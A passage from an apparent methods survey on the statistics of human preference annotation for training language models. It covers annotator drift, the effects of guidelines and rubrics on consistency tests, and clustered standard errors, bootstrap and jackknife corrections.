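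The time between annotators' labels predicted agreement better than anything else in the study. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three annotators labelled within a minute, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets where the gap was more than a day. Later batches had much longer gaps, partly because the student annotators had tests and deadlines, so the effects of fatigue and elapsed time are hard to separate. The near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean that annotators conferred, although the software didn't show them one another's labels.

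Speed was a poor guide to quality. The median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch, but most of the drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Annotators also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

### Evidence of learning

Annotators can change their standards even as they improve. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to label dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. Each annotator labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again.

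On the second pass, annotators took an average of 5.86 minutes per text, down from 6.56, and reported more certainty in their answers. They kept about 65% of their original technique labels. Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.319 to 0.327, a change that was not statistically significant. Annotators rated the work as more demanding after the second pass, so learning and fatigue may have happened together.

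Some of the changes had a clear direction. The total number of labels hardly changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but annotators used "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often. Shifts this large are unlikely to come from random errors and look more like a change of standard. Practice may not have been the only cause, because Markiewicz and colleagues answered annotators' questions in a session after the first 30 texts.

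With 30 labeled examples in its prompt, a language model's overlap with annotators' labels on other texts was 0.521 when the examples had the earlier labels and 0.536 when they had the later ones. The later labels were therefore probably a little better, but an analyst who combined both rounds would still be mixing two standards.

### Evidence of stability

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) found little change within annotation batches. Two of the researchers each read 1,000 sentences containing a stock phrase that had become common in research papers, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They labelled the sentences in two batches on different days, each researcher in their own random order. In each batch, the software showed 40 early sentences again later without identifying them as repeats.

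One annotator gave the same label as before to 76% of the repeated sentences, and the other to 84%. Changes mostly in one direction suggest drift, while balanced changes suggest noise. One annotator changed three sentences to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to another label. The other changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Most of the remaining changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

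The second annotator's standard may have shifted between the batches. This person marked 5.6% of the sentences from 2026 papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, a borderline significant difference. The researchers had analysed the first batch before labelling the second, which could have affected what they noticed. The rate was flat within each batch, but each annotator marked fewer than 100 of the 1,000 sentences as annoying, so a gradual trend would be hard to detect.

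Older research on crowd workers also found stable quality. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed three large image-labelling projects on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The longest lasted nine months. Among annotators who completed at least 100 tasks, average accuracy changed very little:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
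|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Annotators who checked answers became about 25% faster. Hata and colleagues classified about 7% of the annotators who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions as satisficers, because these workers reused generic phrases that would fit almost any image.

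An experiment with 1,134 annotators tested whether people do only as much as they need to get paid. Some had to get at least 96% of the hidden check questions right, and others only 70%. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in every group, even when annotators knew that 70% was enough. Many of those who could see that they had fallen below the 96% threshold stopped working.

People could take a break or leave whenever they liked, so tired or inaccurate annotators may have dropped out of the data. The main analysis followed each person's accuracy over weeks or months, which could average out a decline within each session. The tasks also had mostly factual answers, and an annotator can stay accurate for months on tasks like recognising zebras while gradually changing their mind about how long a good answer should be.

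Together, these studies provide stronger evidence that standards shift between sessions than they do for a steady fall in quality within a session. This fits the gambling experiments, in which people's answers differed more when the sessions were further apart.

### Preference ranking for language models

Little direct evidence exists about fatigue or drift in the comparisons used to train language models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from related jobs, such as moderating violent or abusive content. They propose that strain may lead annotators to prefer more comforting answers, but present this as a hypothesis to test.

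In one model, each annotator's choices follow a Bradley-Terry scale that depends on the annotator's current state, and the pooled choices average over those states. If strain affects a fifth of judgments and raises the chance of choosing the more comforting answer by 15 percentage points in those judgments, that answer's overall win rate rises by three points. Recruiting more annotators under the same conditions would make the estimate of this shift more precise but wouldn't reduce the shift.

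*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare the same pairs of language model responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. People with fixed preferences would also match 68% of the time on average if they chose the response they liked less 20% of the time. The result shows that the choices were unreliable, but not whether the annotators' preferences had changed, and it does not measure fatigue.

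### Preventing and detecting drift

Randomising the order of comparisons is the easiest protection. It works best if each annotator gets a different order, because a shared order may happen to put the same pair last for everyone. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on image generators, randomised the order of 200 comparisons separately for each group of annotators. It also randomised which image appeared on each side, let annotators take breaks, and excluded those who almost always chose the same side. In a small study, researchers can do better by dividing the session into blocks that each contain every pair once, so that a gradual change affects all the pairs almost equally.

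Researchers should also log the time of every judgment. Timestamps show how long someone had been working and when they took breaks. They are less useful for deciding which judgments to delete, since annotators in several of these studies got faster without getting noticeably worse.

An analyst can then add position-in-session terms to the model. Let t run from 0 at the start of the session to 1 at the end. For an annotator who sees option i listed before option j, one possible model is

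log-odds of choosing i = s(t) × (u_i − u_j) + h(t).

Here s(t) measures how strongly utility affects the choice, so it falls if attention fades and rises if the annotator learns. h(t) measures bias toward the first-listed answer, and a rise in it could mean that the annotator has started to satisfice. To allow for a shifting standard, the analyst can give each utility its own trend, u_i + v_i t, and test whether the trends are equal. Adding t to the log-odds would capture only a change in the bias toward the first-listed answer.

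The multiplier s(t) imitates guessing only roughly. In the 80–80–94 example, making half of the answers guesses multiplies the log-odds for A over B by 0.45 and those for A over C by 0.34. A more direct model gives guesses their own share, g(t):

P(i over j) = [1 − g(t)] × (Bradley-Terry probability) + g(t)/2.

This extra flexibility makes the model harder to test. Three options provide only three win rates, and the model has three parameters (two utility differences and a constant guessing share), so it can fit the random-order example perfectly, which leaves nothing to test. Four options provide six win rates for four parameters, which leaves two degrees of freedom. The analyst can also estimate the guessing share separately by including comparisons with an obvious answer. If annotators get 10% of these wrong, about 20% of their answers are guesses, because half of all guesses are right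 by luck.

A simpler check is to compare each annotator's early and late judgments. The pairs must be shown in random order, since otherwise the two halves may contain different pairs. Suppose the guessing share in the 80–80–94 example rises steadily from zero to one half over the session. In the first half of the session, A beats C 2.6 percentage points less often than Bradley-Terry predicts from the other two pairs, and in the second half, 5.3 points less often. A real departure from the scale unrelated to fatigue would be about the same size in both halves.

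The analyst should compare the sizes of these departures, not just whether each half passes the test. The early half contains only half the judgments, so it may pass simply because the test has less power. The analyst should also rule out other explanations for a difference between early and late judgments. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend controlling for the topic of the prompts, the version of the model that wrote the answers, and the annotators' instructions, all of which may change during a long project.

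## Shared guidelines and training

Two annotators who have never met can make the same unusual choice because they read the same instructions. If a company tells its annotators to prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, they will all choose short answers more often. Differences in personal taste partly average out in a large group, but the effect of a shared guideline doesn't, because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

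Training strengthens this link. The annotators for *ReportLogic* (2026), who compared research reports in pairs, all used the same definitions, decision rules and worked examples. For the video benchmark *MultiWorldBench* (2026), each annotator first judged 30 practice samples and went over any mistakes with the researchers. The researchers then inspected a fifth of every batch, partly to see whether the judgments followed the instructions. If more than 10% of the inspected judgments were wrong, they reassigned the whole batch to another annotator. An annotator who sincerely disagreed with the instructions on 15% of items would have a batch of 100 reassigned about 60% of the time.

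### Adding the guideline to the model

The model of graded preferences, in which a score combines utility, personal taste and noise, needs one more term for the guideline. Annotator a's score for option i against option j is then

(u_i − u_j) + G_ij + (u_ai − u_aj) + e.

The new term, G_ij, is the amount by which the guideline shifts everybody's score for that pair.

Now treat the guideline as one of many that the designers could reasonably have written. Let V be the variance of a score across guidelines and annotators, and let rho_g be the guideline's share of it. If N annotators each judge the pair once under the same guideline, their average score has variance

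V × [rho_g + (1 − rho_g)/N].

Adding annotators shrinks the second term but not the first. With rho_g = 0.02, 1,000 annotators provide as much information as about 48 independent judgments, and adding more can never raise that number above 50. A share of 2% is not extreme. For yes-or-no choices between evenly matched answers, it means a typical change in guidelines moves A's win rate by about seven percentage points.

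If A and B are evenly matched on average across the possible guidelines, a nominal 5% test with 1,000 annotators sharing one guideline will show a significant preference about 67% of the time, and more often with more annotators.

An analyst with a single guideline cannot estimate rho_g. Every score for a pair contains the same G_ij, so the analyst can estimate only the total, (u_i − u_j) + G_ij. An average score of 0.5 could come from a real difference of 0.5 with no guideline effect, or from a real difference of −0.1 with a guideline effect of 0.6. Correlations between annotators don't show the guideline effect either, because analysts measure them around the dataset's average, which already includes that effect.

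Comparing existing datasets rarely solves the problem. The four collections of harmful language that Maurer and colleagues analysed differ in their definitions, texts and annotators as well as their guidelines, so any of these could explain a difference in results between two of them.

A shared guideline affects a test on a loop of three options through the sum of its effects on the three comparisons, G_AB + G_BC + G_CA. If the guideline gives each answer a fixed bonus, such as half a point for citing sources, the three terms cancel. Other rules leave a nonzero sum, and collecting more judgments only makes the test more likely to detect it.

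### Rubrics that hide cycles

A scoring rubric can make annotators' choices consistent regardless of what they think. If annotators add up points for each answer and pick the one with the higher total, their choices are transitive because the order of numbers is transitive.

Suppose annotators personally prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by one point each, so the scores around this cycle add up to 3. If they follow the rubric for 80% of judgments and their own preferences for the rest, the rubric's scores cancel out around the cycle and the sum falls to 0.6. Detecting the cycle then takes about 25 times as many judgments, assuming the spread of scores stays the same. The data may easily pass the test, but this mostly shows that the annotators applied the rubric.

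Consistent scores may not measure quality well either. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers evaluate legal work that a language model had produced at three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored each output with an expert-written rubric for some tasks and picked the better output in each pair for others. A lawyer's pairwise choices among three outputs can form a cycle, which is impossible with rubric totals. But rankings based on the pairwise choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the rubric.

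The gap partly reflects length, because the better outputs were usually longer. By reversing which output was longer, the researchers estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better outputs. Each task also had only one rubric, so the study cannot show whether these rubrics were poor or rubric scoring in general works badly for legal writing.

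### A rubric that creates a cycle

Guidelines can also produce cycles in the choices of annotators whose own preferences have none. For example, a rule might require annotators to prefer the more accurate response, unless accuracy differs by one point or less, in which case they must prefer the clearer one. Suppose annotators agree on the following scores.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
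| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 3 |

A and B differ by one point in accuracy, so B beats A on clarity. C beats B for the same reason. But A and C differ by two points, so A beats C on accuracy, and the three choices form a cycle.

Every careful annotator repeats this cycle. If each makes errors on 10% of judgments, B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and C beats A only 10% of the time. The triangle sum is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, far above the limit of 1. Because the choices really are cyclic, correcting for clusters of judgments by the same annotator will not remove this result, and should not. But the result does not show that the annotators' tastes are cyclic.

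Removing "inconsistent" annotators would make the data worse. Someone who follows the rule with a 10% error rate gives three answers that form a cycle 73% of the time, while someone who guesses does so 25% of the time. A filter based on cycles would therefore remove annotators who follow the rule about three times as often as those who guess.

Designers can look for such cycles before collecting data by applying their rule to a few invented sets of scores. In this case, they could replace the rule with a weighted total of accuracy and clarity, or sort responses into fixed accuracy bands and use clarity only within a band. If 8 and above is high and 6 to 7 is medium, A beats both of the others and C beats B, so the cycle disappears.

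### Experiments with different instructions

Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group reported whether they personally felt each post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

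| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking people to apply criteria made little difference until the researchers explained the criteria in detail. Detailed guidelines can mislead anyone who checks a dataset for dependence. They reduce the differences between annotators, so the correlation within each annotator's judgments may look small when the guidelines have the most influence.

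Röttger and colleagues measured agreement on single posts, not the consistency of pairwise choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, where they tested whether training makes people's choices fit a chosen model. Participants learned to play a delivery game with a fixed scoring system, then chose between pairs of routes. The researchers trained one group of ten to compare the points collected along each route and another ten to compare how far each route fell short of the best possible play. They gave a control group neither lesson.

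Everyone learned the same scoring system, but each trained group's judgments fitted the model it had learned better than the control group's did. A good fit to either model would therefore be partly a result of the training. The reported p-values are below 0.01 but are probably too small, because the test compares individual judgments and only ten people per group made them.

Smaller interventions also had an effect. In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, displaying the relevant number beside each route moved choices towards the corresponding model, even though nobody told participants to use it. Changing only the question had weaker and less predictable effects. One question, written to encourage a third model, significantly improved the fit to a different one.

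These experiments used sequences of moves in a game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between their models largely disappear when people judge single responses from a language model. The results show that instructions can change how well choices fit a model, but not how large the effect would be in ordinary RLHF data.

### Whose preferences the test is about

Whether the guideline effect is a problem depends on the annotators' job. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities. Under *extension*, annotators apply the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under *evidence*, they help establish a fact or what a community believes. Under *authority*, they represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

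If annotators are extending a policy, the analyst wants to measure guideline-driven agreement, so G_ij is part of the target quantity. Coyne treats InstructGPT as such a case because its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and chose annotators partly for agreeing with them. The standard error should account for variation between annotators, but not for other guidelines the company might have written. Testing for cycles is still useful because a cycle may reveal a contradiction in the policy.

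If annotators are reporting their own preferences, or those of their community, agreement caused by the guidelines contaminates the data. Coyne argues that agreement is then a poor check on quality, because annotators should be free to disagree. It is also inconsistent to choose people for agreeing with the designers, train them on the designers' examples, and then present their choices as the public's, even if those choices pass a consistency test.

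When annotators' judgments are used as evidence about facts, some influence from the guideline is welcome. An instruction to check every citation, for example, should make the judgments more accurate. But if the guideline contains a factual error, every annotator may repeat it, and both agreement and consistency will look excellent. Detecting the error requires comparison with an outside source.

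Real projects don't always fit one category. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as mainly evidence-based, because the researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with annotators in a shared chat channel, which could have made their judgments dependent even without a detailed rulebook. When instructions are vague, some annotators may apply company policy while others follow their own values. The pooled choices then mix answers to two different questions and may fail to fit a single scale for that reason alone.

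Treating guideline effects as contamination assumes that annotators had preferences before they read the guidelines. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that developers may treat the effects of how they ask questions as if they were human values. But if people form their preferences on the spot, removing the guideline would leave annotators to rely on other cues, such as the wording of the question. Where people have no settled view, there may be no uncontaminated preference to recover.

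Guidelines rarely decide every case. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) studied how much is left to annotators by checking pairs of responses against 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. They used the language model GPT-4o to decide which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs in two safety datasets. Annotators had to use their own discretion in those pairs, and also in pairs where no principle favoured either response.

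When the relevant principles all supported the same response, human annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so in between 14% and 20% of cases, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Calling these choices arbitrary, as Buyl and colleagues do, goes too far, because the 21 principles weren't the annotators' actual instructions and GPT-4o may have misapplied them. When GPT-4o was the annotator, it went against the principles less than 1% of the time, as expected, since it also decided which response they supported.

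The conflicts matter more for consistency tests than the exact rate of disagreement. A guideline may determine the choice for one pair and leave another to personal taste, so a single value of rho_g averages over very different cases.

### Random guideline versions and control groups

Researchers who want to know about preferences beyond one rulebook can write several versions and assign them to annotators at random. With K versions and N annotators divided equally between them, the variance of the average becomes

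V × [rho_g/K + (1 − rho_g)/N].

The table shows this as the equivalent number of independent judgments when rho_g is 0.02 and each annotator judges the pair once.

| Annotators | 1 version | 4 versions | 10 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 68 | 85 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 167 | 336 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 196 | 477 |

With one version, going from 1,000 to 10,000 annotators adds almost no information. Four versions with 1,000 annotators provide more than three times as much information as one version with 10,000.

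The guideline versions need to differ in substance, ideally because different people wrote them. Four paraphrases of one rule would all reproduce the accuracy-and-clarity cycle. Every version should also cover every pair. Otherwise, guideline effects, like personal tastes, may not cancel around the loop.

The analyst can then run the loop test separately for each version. If the cycle appears only under the rule with a one-point threshold, that rule is the likely cause. If it appears under all versions, the annotators' own preferences become a more plausible explanation. But four versions give only four independent estimates of the guideline effect, so the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is too low for conclusions about guidelines in general.

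Random versions of the guidelines take time and money, because somebody has to write each one and train annotators to use it. They also leave a company that wants to train a model on a single policy with many judgments that follow a different one. A small pilot study avoids most of this waste.

An uninstructed control group is simpler and lets the analyst estimate G_ij directly by subtracting the control group's average from the instructed group's. *CounterCount* (2026) used a similar design to study how people count objects in altered images. Two groups passed the same qualification test and used the same interface, but only one was warned that counts might be unrealistic. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, but the analyst still has to allow for chance differences because each group contains different people.

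"Uninstructed" is a matter of degree, because annotators need some question to answer. Researchers should choose a neutral one, such as which response the annotator prefers, and keep everything else the same.

A control group needs to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a guideline that raises A's win rate from 60% to 65%, a study needs about 1,470 independent judgments in each group. Assigning only a tenth of annotators to the control group saves money on judgments that may be useless for training, but it makes the standard error of the estimated effect about 1.7 times as large as an even split would. Large control groups are expensive when the annotators are experts. Yang and colleagues valued the 242 hours their lawyers spent on about 3,000 evaluations at $48,500.

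When the data already exist, the analyst can group judgments by guideline version, or by vendor if each company trained its own annotators. This takes little work if somebody recorded the source of every judgment. It gives a less clear answer than random assignment because vendors also differ in whom they hire, how much they pay and what software they use. With one guideline and one vendor, there is only one group, so grouping cannot measure the guideline's effect.

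Annotators can also record which rule decided each judgment. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that most projects lose this information. In the accuracy-and-clarity example, the record would show that clarity decided two comparisons and accuracy the third, so a designer could trace the cycle to the rule. Recording a reason adds work to every judgment, and annotators may choose first and then look for a rule to justify the choice.

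## Clustered standard errors, resampling and adjusted test statistics

When all annotators follow the same guideline, the data cannot show how much that guideline affects their judgments. Differences between annotators are easier to handle because even a small study has several annotators and can measure how much they vary.

Suppose 20 annotators each judge 50 pairs in a swap test and choose the first-listed answer in 560 of the 1,000 judgments. If order had no effect, they would choose it about 500 times. Under the iid assumption, the share of first-listed choices has a standard error of √(0.25/1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. The observed share is 6 points above 50%, so z = 6/1.58 = 3.8, which would be strong evidence of an order effect if the assumption held.

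If rho is 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and dividing z by √3.45 lowers it to 2.04. The usual cut-off of 1.96 is slightly too low here, because a standard error based on 20 annotators is uncertain. The t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom allows for this and has a cut-off of 2.09, so the result just misses significance. If rho is 0.1, the statistic falls to 1.56.

An analyst who knows the workloads but has no annotator identifiers can use this calculation to find the value of rho above which the order effect is no longer significant, which is 0.047 here. Clicking habits could easily produce a rho that large, so the analyst should not rely on the significant result.

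### The cluster-robust variance

With annotator identifiers, nobody has to guess rho. Suppose the 20 annotators chose the first-listed answer this many times out of 50:

17, 19, 20, 21, 22, 23, 23, 26, 26, 27, 29, 30, 30, 33, 33, 34, 35, 36, 37, 39.

The analyst can calculate a clustered standard error as follows:

1. Subtract the average, 28, from each annotator's count. The differences range from −11 to 11.
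2. Square the differences and add them up, which gives 820.
3. Multiply by 20/19, because the average comes from the same data, and divide by 1,000², the square of the number of judgments.
4. Take the square root, which is 2.94 percentage points.

The statistic is 6/2.94 = 2.04, with a p-value of about 0.055. The iid formula squares each judgment's residual separately, while the clustered formula sums each annotator's residuals before squaring. An annotator whose residuals mostly have the same sign therefore contributes much more to the variance.

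MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) explain in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that clustered standard errors allow any pattern of dependence within a cluster. For annotation data, that includes runs of identical clicks, remembered answers and stable habits. The method assumes that different annotators' judgments are independent and that the analyst knows who made each one. It corrects only the standard error, so it does not help when the estimate itself is wrong, as it is if everyone judges one pair last, when they are tired.

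For Bradley-Terry and similar models, the same idea gives the sandwich variance:

H⁻¹ × (sum over annotators of s_a s_aᵀ) × H⁻¹.

For each option, the vector s_a contains the number of times annotator a chose that option minus the number the fitted model predicts. The matrix H measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the utilities move away from their fitted values. The sandwich estimator is named for the two copies of H⁻¹ on either side of the annotators' totals.

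The full matrix matters because the same dependence can affect two tests in opposite ways. In the survey of Vienna students, Cattelan uses a model with independent comparisons to test whether St. Gallen's utility differs from Milan's, and gets a statistic of 1.98. But nine of each student's 15 comparisons involve at least one of these universities, and a student who likes Milan will tend to favour it across comparisons. A design effect of only 1.03 would bring the statistic below 1.96. A test on a loop of three universities could become stronger, because stable tastes largely cancel around the loop. The sandwich matrix gives a suitable standard error for both tests.

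Clusters should contain all of an annotator's judgments, not just those from one session, because habits carry over between sessions. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clustering too finely usually makes tests reject far too often, and that the problem grows with the size of the clusters. Subtracting each annotator's average removes all of the dependence only if a habit affects every judgment equally, but an annotator might favour the first-listed answer only when both answers are long.

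### One score per annotator

A simpler method is to calculate one score for each annotator and run an ordinary t-test on the scores. In the swap test, the score is the annotator's share of first-listed choices. The scores average 56% with a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points, so the standard error is 13.1/√20 = 2.94 points. This is the same as before because the two methods are identical when everyone makes the same number of judgments.

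When annotators judge different numbers of pairs, a pooled share and an average of annotators' scores measure slightly different things. The pooled share gives more weight to annotators who judged more pairs, while the average counts everyone equally. If a few prolific annotators have learned to click quickly on the left, the two results could differ greatly.

For a linear loop test, an annotator's score is the sum of their average preferences around the loop. Using this score requires no separate estimate of rho and gives a smaller standard error when tastes cancel around the loop.

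Scores based on log-odds are less reliable. An annotator who prefers A to B 90% of the time will choose A in 17 out of 17 judgments about one time in six, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. MacKinnon and colleagues describe Ibragimov and Müller's remedy, which is to merge clusters until the quantity of interest can be estimated in each. An analyst could divide 100 annotators at random into 20 groups of five, fit the model to each group and run the t-test on the 20 results. Each group still mixes several people's utilities, so the test does not show that any individual follows the model.

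### Resampling whole annotators

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many artificial datasets from the real one. Drawing individual judgments would again wrongly treat them as iid, so the analyst draws annotators instead. In the swap test, each artificial dataset contains 20 annotators drawn at random with replacement, each with all 50 of their judgments, so some annotators appear more than once and others not at all.

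The standard deviation of the share across these datasets is about 2.86 percentage points. A simple 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 50.4% to 61.6% and excludes 50%, although the t-test did not reject the null hypothesis. The interval is too narrow because the bootstrap leaves out the factor of 20/19 and the interval does not account for uncertainty in the standard error.

A better procedure is to calculate a t-statistic in each artificial dataset and use those values to set the cut-off. The numerator of each t-statistic must be the share in that dataset minus 56%, because 56% is the true share in the data the analyst is resampling. Subtracting 50% would build the observed order effect into the null distribution and make real effects hard to detect.

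In 2008, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller proposed the wild cluster bootstrap, another method for data with few clusters. It starts from the null hypothesis, under which each annotator should choose the first-listed answer 25 times. The real counts differ from this by between −8 and 14. To make an artificial dataset, the analyst tosses a coin for each annotator and, if the coin lands tails, reverses the sign of that person's whole difference. The p-value, about 0.06 in this example, is the share of artificial datasets with a t-statistic at least as far from zero as the real one.

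Five annotators give only 32 combinations of signs. Even if all five favour the first-listed answer, the all-positive and all-negative combinations are equally extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/32, or 0.0625. With seven annotators, as in WorldJen, the minimum is 0.016.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap for nearly all linear regressions. It does not apply directly to a Bradley-Terry model, but an analyst can resample whole annotators instead. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that little is known about how well bootstrap methods work in nonlinear models.

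### Few annotators and uneven workloads

There is no safe minimum number of annotators. MacKinnon and colleagues report that clustered t-tests can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases and unreliable with 200 in unfavourable ones. Much depends on how evenly the data are spread across clusters.

In one extreme simulation, a single cluster contained half of all observations. Adding more small clusters made the test worse, and with 201 clusters the nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis almost half the time.

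The algebra for a simple share shows how this happens. Suppose one annotator makes half of the judgments and 200 others make the rest. The others' average will be close to the true share. If the prolific annotator's share is too high by d, the overall share is too high by d/2. But the clustered formula uses the difference between the annotator's share and the overall share, which is only d/2 because the annotator's own judgments have raised the overall share. The resulting standard error is about d/4, so the t-statistic is about 2 whatever the value of d. The cut-off is 1.97, so small variations among the other annotators determine whether the test rejects.

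An alternative called the jackknife leaves out one annotator at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. In this example, leaving out the prolific annotator moves the share by d/2, so the t-statistic is about 1 and the test almost never rejects. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations of regressions in which the largest cluster held almost 53% of the data. Tests based on the jackknife still rejected too often, but much less often than tests based on the usual formula.

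The jackknife also shows whether a result depends on one annotator. In the swap test, the share of first-listed choices stays between 54.8% and 57.2% whichever annotator is left out.

A few very small clusters do not make the test less reliable. If 25 annotators make 200 judgments each and 15 others make only a few, the test performs as it would with 25 annotators. Reporting 40 annotators would overstate the evidence.

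Analysts can look for these problems in their own data with a placebo test, an idea that MacKinnon and colleagues trace to work on labour economics. For annotation, they could assign each annotator at random to one of two imaginary groups, test for a difference between the groups at the 5% level, and repeat this 1,000 times. A sound test will produce a significant difference about 50 times. With 50 judgments per annotator and a rho of 0.05, an iid test will produce a significant difference about 290 times.

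### More annotators or more judgments

At a rho of 0.05, the 1,000 judgments in the swap test carry as much information as 290 independent ones. Ten times as many judgments from the same 20 people would be equivalent to only 385, and no number of additional judgments from them could raise this above 400. Spreading the original 1,000 judgments over more people helps much more.

| Annotators | Judgments each | Equivalent independent judgments | Approximate power if the true share is 56% |
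|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 168 | 29% |
| 20 | 50 | 290 | 50% |
| 100 | 10 | 690 | 88% |
| 200 | 5 | 833 | 93% |

New annotators cost money to recruit and train. If this costs as much as c judgments, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is to ask each annotator for about

√(c(1 − rho)/rho) judgments.

With c = 20 and rho = 0.05, this is about 19 judgments. If training costs as much as 100 judgments, it rises to about 44. These figures apply to quantities that have the full design effect, such as the share of first-listed choices. In a loop test where every annotator judges every pair, tastes cancel, so there is less reason to spread the work across so many annotators.

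### Correcting a lack-of-fit test

In the earlier example of the test by Singh and Davidov, annotators prefer A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2 and A to C by 2, so the preferences around the loop add up to T = 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. With iid judgments, T has variance 1.2, so the statistic is 3²/1.2 = 7.5.

To allow for dependence, an analyst can replace the iid covariance matrix of the three averages with a clustered estimate:

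1. Subtract each pair's average from the judgments of that pair.
2. Add up the results separately for every annotator and pair.
3. For any two pairs, multiply each annotator's two totals and sum the products over annotators.
4. Divide by the product of the two pairs' numbers of judgments, and multiply by the small-sample factor G/(G − 1) for G annotators.

Two of the three rows below use clustered estimates. Dependence has doubled the variance of every average in both, but their test results are very different.

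| Data | Variance of each average | Covariance of any two averages | Variance of T | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iid judgments | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 7.5 |
| A separate team for each pair | 0.8 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.75 |
| Every annotator judges every pair | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 15 |

The negative covariances in the last row come from tastes that cancel around the loop. An analyst who only doubled the variance of every average would get a test statistic of 3.75 in both designs and could miss the lack of fit in the second, because the cut-off for one loop is 3.84 with many annotators and 4.38 with 20.

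Testing many loops at once is harder. Six systems form 15 pairs, and their preferences can depart from a single scale in ten independent ways. A Wald test checks all ten together, but it requires inverting a ten-by-ten covariance matrix, and 20 annotators are too few to estimate that matrix well. MacKinnon and colleagues give an adjusted cut-off that is correct under strong assumptions, including clusters of equal size. For this test with 20 annotators, the adjusted cut-off is about 57, compared with 18.3 for the ordinary chi-square test.

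The Rao-Scott adjustment avoids the inversion. J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed it in the 1980s for chi-square tests on survey data, in which people from the same area often give similar answers. Here, it keeps Singh and Davidov's original statistic. The null distribution is still a weighted sum of ten chi-squares, but the weights come from the clustered covariance matrix.

The simplest version divides the statistic by the average weight and uses the ordinary chi-square cut-off. This is exact only if the weights are equal. A second version also adjusts for the spread of the weights, measured by a², their variance divided by their squared mean. It divides the statistic by both the average weight and (1 + a²), and reduces the degrees of freedom from r to r/(1 + a²).

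Suppose five of the weights are 2, the other five are 6, and the statistic is 76. The simple version gives 76/4 = 19, which exceeds the cut-off of 18.3. In the second version, a² is 0.25, so the result is 76/5 = 15.2 on eight degrees of freedom, just below the cut-off of 15.5. Neither version accounts for uncertainty in the weights, so both can reject too often when there are few annotators.

A bootstrap must also keep each annotator's judgments together. For large sets of options, Singh and Davidov resample individual residuals and add them to the fitted scale, which separates an annotator's judgments and destroys the dependence among them. Even with iid errors, their method can reject slightly too often. With 30 options and data for only half or a third of the pairs, the nominal 5% test had a false-alarm rate of about 7%.

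### When annotators share prompts

Judgments of the same prompt can be dependent even if different people make them. Suppose all 20 annotators in the swap test judge the same 50 prompts, and everyone sees the answers to a given prompt in the same order. If the better answer wins 70% of the time, the first-listed answer wins 70% of judgments on prompts where it is better and 30% on the others. These differences between prompts make up 16% of the variance.

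Clustering standard errors by annotator misses most of the dependence that arises when annotators judge the same items. Herbert Clark made a similar criticism of language experiments in 1973. Researchers allowed for the choice of participants but treated the words in their experiments as the only words of interest.

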